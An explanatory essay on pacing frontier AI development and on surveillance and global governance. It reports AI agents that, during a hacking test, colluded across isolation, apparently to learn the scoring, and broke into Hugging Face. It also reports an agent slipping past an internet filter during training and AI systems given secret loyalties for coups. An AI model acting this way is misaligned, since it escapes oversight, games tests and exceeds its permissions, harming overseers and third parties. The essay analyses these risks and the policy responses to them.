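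Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency for technology instead of adding more patches. That would probably take years, so governments would still need quick measures against present dangers. They could give each emergency measure an expiry date and start work on the permanent law at the same time. An expiry date may not end a measure, though, because legislatures can renew it. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing some of them until March 2020.

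## Can the development of AI be slowed down?

The alternative to shortening institutions' response lag is to make each doubling of AI capability take longer. Suppose it takes institutions 48 months to produce a working rule and capability doubles every four months. Capability would double 12 times before the rule works, growing by a factor of 2^12 = 4,096. If the doubling time were eight months, capability would double only six times and grow by a factor of 64.

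| What happens during the 48 months | Doublings | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 4,096 times |
| One delay of six weeks | 11.7 | about 3,200 times |
| One complete pause of a year | 9 | 512 times |
| Doubling every eight months throughout | 6 | 64 times |

A single delay achieves much less than a lasting reduction in speed, because the old doubling time returns as soon as the delay ends.

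### Pacing, banning, pausing and withholding

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI systems above a specified capability level. Development continues on an adjustable schedule.

Some proposed bans have no fixed end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. More than 50,000 people signed the call, according to AI Safety Newsletter. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban, according to WPXI.

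A company's pause applies only to that company and lasts only as long as it chooses. If it delays a release instead, customers can't use the finished model, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, raised this option, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities. Withholding a model protects people from customers who would misuse it, but doesn't prevent accidents inside AI companies, where the trouble of 2026 began.

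### From the Hugging Face attack to a delayed model

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's report found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to an Anadolu Agency report at the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

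Between those two disclosures, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The employees wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

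On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further and called for companies to slow down now. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable swarm with the same faults as the one in July could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

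1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. These embedded evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
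3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that nobody had said which forthcoming model would be delayed as a result. But in September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model.

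The two companies also held back other work. OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause. Mynavi News reported the two November measures in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Company and month | What it held back | For how long |
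|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Tests: no end date announced; environments: several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Training: until it is confident in new safeguards |
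| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Anthropic, November | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model, as a trial |

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

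### Washington, Beijing and the new Congress

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown almost immediately. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees leadership in AI as central to the contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible. In November he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global attempt to "control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

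He has nevertheless agreed to talk to China. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official statements that differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims, which include sharing good practice in testing advanced models. After the leaders met in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions, but no written statement from the meeting included this. None of these aims limits how fast either country develops AI, but a working incident channel could make such a limit easier to negotiate later.

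The November elections improved the chances of an American AI law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

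Wiblin suggests ways round the veto, such as attaching money for the government's AI testing centre to a bill the president can hardly refuse. He doubts these would be enough and expects a real slowdown to require another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. Public opinion is less of an obstacle. In a September poll cited by WPXI, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

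According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills before Congress that deals directly with pacing. Two Democrats and a Republican have published it as a discussion draft. It would let the testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or what goes into building them, and require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time.

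### What a limit could restrict

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe four ways a government could slow AI development. They would generally start with the simplest, then choose between the second and third.

| Limit | Example | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary halt to improving the best models | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That no training is taking place |
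| Computing power | At least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research | Where the computing power goes |
| Automated AI research | Only models that finished training nine months ago may help | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk | Less than 1 per cent existential risk a month | Whether the company's safety case is sound |

The second option would let a company use at most 5 per cent of its computing power for unpublished work on better models. It avoids arguments about what counts as safety research by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power set aside for it. A company would gain little by passing off valuable capability research as safety research, because its competitors could read it.

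The third option acts on the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because a fixed wait slows research more when progress is faster. The next table shows how much more capable the newest model would be than the newest one researchers could use.

| Length of the wait | If capability doubles every four months | If it doubles every month |
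|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 90 days (the upper end of Amodei's proposal) | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| Nine months (Lifland and colleagues) | 4.8 times | 512 times |

At today's speeds, Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly restricts its research, though it gives people some time to study a new model before it helps build another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend it.

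Lifland and colleagues consider the fourth option the best if governments could run it well, because companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even when those methods were less efficient. But the limit they give as an example, a risk of 1 per cent a month, is very loose. It adds up to 11 per cent over a year, or 45 per cent if five companies each ran that risk independently. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely, so a company might also pass by finding a lenient assessor.

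They think the United States could impose the simplest limits today with little preparation, then try to turn them into an international agreement. A treaty could use the same limits on computing power or automated research, but the method of checking would have to change because a government that allows its own auditors into a laboratory will not readily admit a rival's.

### What inspectors can and cannot establish

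Inspectors can check some things fairly easily, such as whether a developer has started a very large training run. Such a run needs tens of thousands of chips and an enormous supply of electricity, so it would be hard to hide from people working inside the company. Embedded evaluators could confirm, for example, that Anthropic does not start pretraining its next model before January. Six METR researchers have worked there since mid-October with access similar to employees', according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

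In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that AI companies have not fully kept the promise of employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that audits will achieve little if companies face no consequences for doing badly in them.

The pace of progress is much harder to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a law had allowed no more than twice the earlier pace, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had obeyed it, even after nearly three months inside the company. For now, limits on things inspectors can count, such as chips and dates, are therefore easier to enforce than limits on capability.

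Even counting chips is difficult when more than one country is involved. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major customer of the chip maker Nvidia, was accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues report that US officials spent months investigating the company before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that the government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. Nvidia now plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are.

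Inspectors may know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a record of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare these records with the developer's account of the training run. A country might then be able to prove that it was keeping to a limit without handing over the model, but rival governments have never tried this on each other. Better algorithms would also make cheating easier, because a secret data centre would need less computing power each year to train an equally capable model.

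### If rivals carry on

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July letter accepted that no company can realistically slow down alone. Google showed why when, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November while Anthropic was delaying its next training run. A law that bound every American company would deal with this problem within the United States, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

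ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the assumption that Chinese companies would maintain their present speed. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, based on release dates. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which on its own should give them a lead of about 13 months. By one estimate, Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

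By a rough calculation, if American companies halved their pace while China kept to its own, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months. If China also slowed by a quarter because it had fewer American models to copy, the lead would last 28 months. Limits on computing power might set American companies back less than it seems. If 16 times the computing power puts a developer 13 months ahead, each halving of American companies' supply would set them back a little over three months.

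These figures make a unilateral slowdown of about a year look less reckless than its critics suggest, but they do not support an indefinite one. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If these defences last, Chinese companies will fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown will then hold them back less because they will depend less on American models. Theft would also weaken the reply to those critics, since a thief can catch up with the leader at once. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls on chips and better protection against theft.

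### Stored-up computing power

Chip factories would keep working during a slowdown. At the recent growth rate, companies might be able to end a one-year pause with a training run 4.5 times as large as the last. After a two-year pause, it could be 20 times as large. Capability might then jump within a few months, after regulators had become used to a slower pace.

The jump would probably leave AI no more capable than it would have been without the pause, and researchers would have had extra time to make it safer. But institutions handle sudden change less well than gradual change. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limits in stages, as Lifland and colleagues propose for models used in research. They might also limit the supply of chips, but that would hurt ordinary users. Requiring companies to use most of their chips for customers keeps those chips useful during the slowdown,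 though it leaves them available for training as soon as the rule ends.

### Lives that a delay could cost

Amodei takes the harm from delay seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a slowdown would mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured in time.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about six million more deaths. The world has just over eight billion people, so the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Amodei expects a delay of a year or two to reduce the danger greatly, which would be well above that threshold.

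The calculation counts every death equally and ignores future generations. Someone who expected AI to extend healthy lives by centuries would consider delay more harmful. But slowing AI development need not delay most medical research, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and clinical trials would take as long as before.

### Competition law and time well spent

An agreement among competitors to hold back better products is close to what competition law exists to prevent, even if their motive is safety. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Each company is still legally free to slow down on its own, and shared safety standards carry less legal risk than a joint limit on output. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him arguing that companies should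 set such standards while legislators work, because laws take time to pass. A law imposing the same limit on everyone would remove most of the legal problem, so this objection mainly supports slowing AI by law instead of by private agreement.

The time gained by a slowdown might also be wasted. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Reassigning staff is better evidence of serious intent than publishing an essay, but the number reassigned does not show how much safer the next model will be.

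Governments could waste the time gained from a slowdown more easily than companies could. If a longer doubling time made legislators feel less urgency and their lag grew from 48 months to 96, capability would again grow 4,096-fold before the rule worked. A slowdown would therefore do the most good if it came with deadlines for the permanent safeguards. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt to all frontier development, expects a pause to give Congress enough time to write good laws, but the long wait for a general American privacy law suggests that it would not.

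### What the companies' own pauses prove

The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can stop a training run or delay a new model when they decide to, even under strong competition. The companies could apparently bear the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced its delay, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

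It is much less clear that the pauses slowed progress at the frontier. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and smaller research projects have continued while its next model is delayed. By January the company may have more chips and better methods, which could help it make up some of the lost six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commercial cost may be substantial, but if capability doubles every four months, six weeks of progress adds only about 27 per cent.

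The pauses also do not show that a short delay makes AI safe. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, and about three weeks later another of its agents got past its internet controls. The company may have fixed the faults behind the July attack and then encountered a different one, but its own judgement that it was ready to resume was not enough to prevent another incident.

Each company chose what to stop and when to resume, so outsiders cannot tell how much the pauses changed. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. If it did so while Google and OpenAI released better models, that would be far stronger evidence of restraint than a six-week delay announced in advance, especially if METR's researchers confirmed that training had not begun.

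## How much control would be too much?

Enforcing a limit on AI worldwide would require an authority that could inspect every company and punish any that cheated. Stopping a small group from using a cheap weapon might take far more power, because the authority would have to watch ordinary people. Such powers could prevent a catastrophe, but whoever held them could also use them to make a tyranny permanent.

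### Watching everyone, governing everywhere

Bostrom sees only two general remedies if his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. One is preventive policing so reliable that no individual or small group could carry out a seriously illegal act. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. Policing would deal with "easy nukes", and global governance with a "safe first strike". Preventing the release of a virus that one person could make and that would kill billions would require both, since any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

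Bostrom illustrates the first remedy with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price he supposes the technology might fall to, not an estimate of today's cost.

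Bostrom also argues that governments could not safely wait until they needed such a system. It would take many years to build, and they might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. They could build it early and leave it mostly unused, but he accepts that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle once built.

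Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that better policing at home could make war between states worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom's paper does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which criticises the two remedies, the critic conceded that Bostrom offers a reason to favour them, not a final verdict.

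### A thousand false alarms for each plotter

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If a monitoring system identified all 8,000 and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it would produce about eight million false alarms, or a thousand for each real case.

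| Share of innocent people flagged | False alarms | False alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 8,000 | 1 |

Bostrom suggests that if easily made bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If governments relied on a system with a 0.1 per cent error rate, they would imprison eight million innocent people. The world's prisons now hold about 11 million people. To reach Bostrom's ratio, the system would have to become ten times as accurate, and governments would still imprison 800,000 innocent people.

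False alarms do not make mass monitoring impossible, because an alarm need not lead to prison. If each alarm took an officer an hour to check, about 4,500 full-time officers could check eight million a year. But continuous monitoring assesses each person repeatedly. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, checking the alarms would take about 1.6 million officers. If the errors were also independent from day to day, an innocent person would have a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year.

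A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If it cleared 99.9 per cent of the innocent people and kept 90 per cent of the plotters, about 8,000 innocent people and 7,200 plotters would remain under suspicion. But the police would also let 800 plotters go. If each of them could destroy a city, the police would have to treat weaker evidence as suspicious, and false alarms would rise again.

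When South Wales Police used facial recognition around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were wrong. Facial recognition has improved since then, but matching a face to a photograph is much easier than recognising an intention. Developers would also have very few real examples for training a system to identify someone planning to end civilisation.

### Tyrannies that outlive their founders

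The economist Bryan Caplan argues that world government could be a greater threat than the dangers it was meant to prevent. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a book chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He was particularly worried that people would create one because of exaggerated fears of doom.

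Caplan first explains why past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a regime can last only if each generation of leaders believes in it. As long as freer countries exist, future leaders have to learn from them to avoid falling behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to learn from or lose to. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that a world government's victims would have nowhere to go.

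North Korea partly supports Caplan's argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has handed power from father to son twice, while cutting most North Koreans off from the outside world. The country has become far poorer than South Korea as a result. A world government could isolate its people from other ideas without falling behind anyone.

Technology might also solve a dictatorship's problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* describes how a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue the same aims after the dictator's death. It roughly estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1 per cent over about the next century. Caplan, who wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger, put the chance at 5 per cent over a thousand years, or about 0.5 per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly.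 The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence, because both are guesses and they do not describe quite the same outcome.

A small chance of permanent tyranny can outweigh the benefit of worldwide monitoring, because the risk that monitoring would reduce is also small. If monitoring halved the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30, that risk would fall by about 1.7 percentage points. If it also raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two points, and the two outcomes were equally bad, the world would be worse off. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely, so anyone who proposes such a system should have to show that its benefit is large.

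### Seizing power with AI

A lasting tyranny could begin without a world government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, because a coup would no longer need many people to cooperate.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that security tests would miss and that would take effect after the armed forces had installed them. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves an AI system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

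Some safety measures would make the last of these easier. If a government restricted the most capable AI to a single national project, fewer criminals could misuse it, but nobody could match the project's leaders. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to share their best systems with several groups and let auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

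Sharing control of a dangerous technology among several organisations conflicts with the goal of keeping it in few hands, but less than it seems to, because the number of holders can still be small. Five organisations that watch one another add much less risk of misuse than a public release would, and they make it considerably harder for any one of them to take over.

### Inspection that keeps secrets

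Nielsen points out that societies already rely on surveillance to prevent fires, plane crashes and the spread of nuclear weapons. He worries that watchers gain power over the people they watch. He wants technical design, or even the laws of physics, to protect people's rights, because a trusted authority is "a single point of failure". He does not think anyone knows how to do this in general, but he considers encrypted DNA screening and zero-knowledge nuclear inspection promising.

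SecureDNA, a free screening system, cuts each DNA order into short pieces and scrambles them before they leave the supplier. Several servers, each with part of a secret key, then transform the pieces so that a database can compare them with dangerous sequences scrambled in the same way. This keeps both the harmless orders and the list of dangerous sequences secret, but it doesn't settle who decides what belongs on the list. In 2024 Carsten Baum and colleagues reported that they had used the system to screen 67 million base pairs of real DNA products from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, a small part of what the industry makes.

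Zero-knowledge inspection lets an inspector confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in *Nature* in 2014. The inspector first picks a warhead from a deployed missile as a reference, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. Technicians then send neutrons through the reference and the object they are checking, and detectors behind each count how many get through.

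Before the test, the warhead's owner secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the expected pattern. If a real warhead would add 300 counts at one point, the owner loads 700 there, so the total is 1,000. A real warhead gives about 1,000 at every point, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. A fake that let through 500 neutrons at that point would give 1,200. The owner could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. The cheat then succeeds half the time in one round, but only once in 1,024 attempts over ten.

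Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the method in 2016 by using it to tell apart arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes. No publicly known inspection has used it on a real warhead, and it cannot find warheads that a country has hidden.

Both techniques compare something with a known example, such as a dangerous sequence or a genuine warhead. There is no such example of a person planning mass murder. Bostrom hopes that a surveillance system could reveal only what a decision-maker legitimately needs to know, but nobody has shown that a system covering all of daily life could do this.

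### One authority or several

Bostrom also suggests that a surveillance system should operate only with the permission of several independent bodies. Suppose each body has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant's control and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing permission in an emergency.

| Who must agree | Chance that a tyrant could use the system | Chance that it works in an emergency |
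|---|---|---|
| One authority | 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| All of three | 0.1 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Any two of three | 2.8 per cent | 97 per cent |

Requiring any two of the three bodies is better in both respects than relying on one authority. The advantage depends on the bodies being truly independent. If one president appoints the heads of all three, a tyrant may need to win only one election.

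Two overlapping authorities inspect the nuclear industries of Argentina and Brazil. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects both countries. Anyone cheating would have to deceive both the neighbouring country's inspectors and the IAEA. But overlapping authorities act more slowly when they disagree, which would matter if officials had only hours to stop an attack.

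### Matching the control to the threat

The IAEA can protect people without watching them because it only has to track scarce nuclear materials. It monitors more than 1,300 facilities and other locations for a few cents a year per person worldwide, compared with $140 for the Panopticon. Similarly narrow controls would be possible for some biological threats. Bostrom suggests background checks in certain laboratories, tracking key equipment, and limiting DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long.

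| Control | What must be true of the threat | Who could reverse the control |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a few materials or facilities | It needs something scarce that is hard to make in secret | National governments, by leaving the agreement |
| Checking orders and licensing laboratories | It needs specialised supplies, and nearly all suppliers take part | Legislatures and courts |
| Watching particular suspects | Plotters give themselves away early enough for a judge to see evidence | The judge, or a higher court |
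| Watching everyone | One person could kill millions with ordinary materials, no defence would work, and preparations would be visible in time | Possibly only the people who run the system |
| A world authority with power over states | One uncooperative state could doom the rest, and treaties cannot stop it | Only institutions inside that authority |

Making controls easy to reverse has a drawback too. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. A world authority could have forbidden it to leave, but the same rule would also have trapped countries with good reasons for leaving.

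No known technology meets all the conditions that would justify watching everyone. Bostrom would reply that by the time one does, it may be too late to start building a surveillance system. That is a good reason to prepare narrower controls early, but a weaker reason to keep a complete surveillance system on standby. If a tyrant had a 0.1 per cent chance of seizing such a system each year, the risk would reach about 5 per cent over 50 years, even if the technology it was meant to guard against never appeared.

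Surveillance is also hard to end when people do not know about it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned the details only in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents to journalists. The following year, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, about 14 years after it began. A leak like Snowden's would be harder in the Panopticon, because cameras would record anyone who attempted it.
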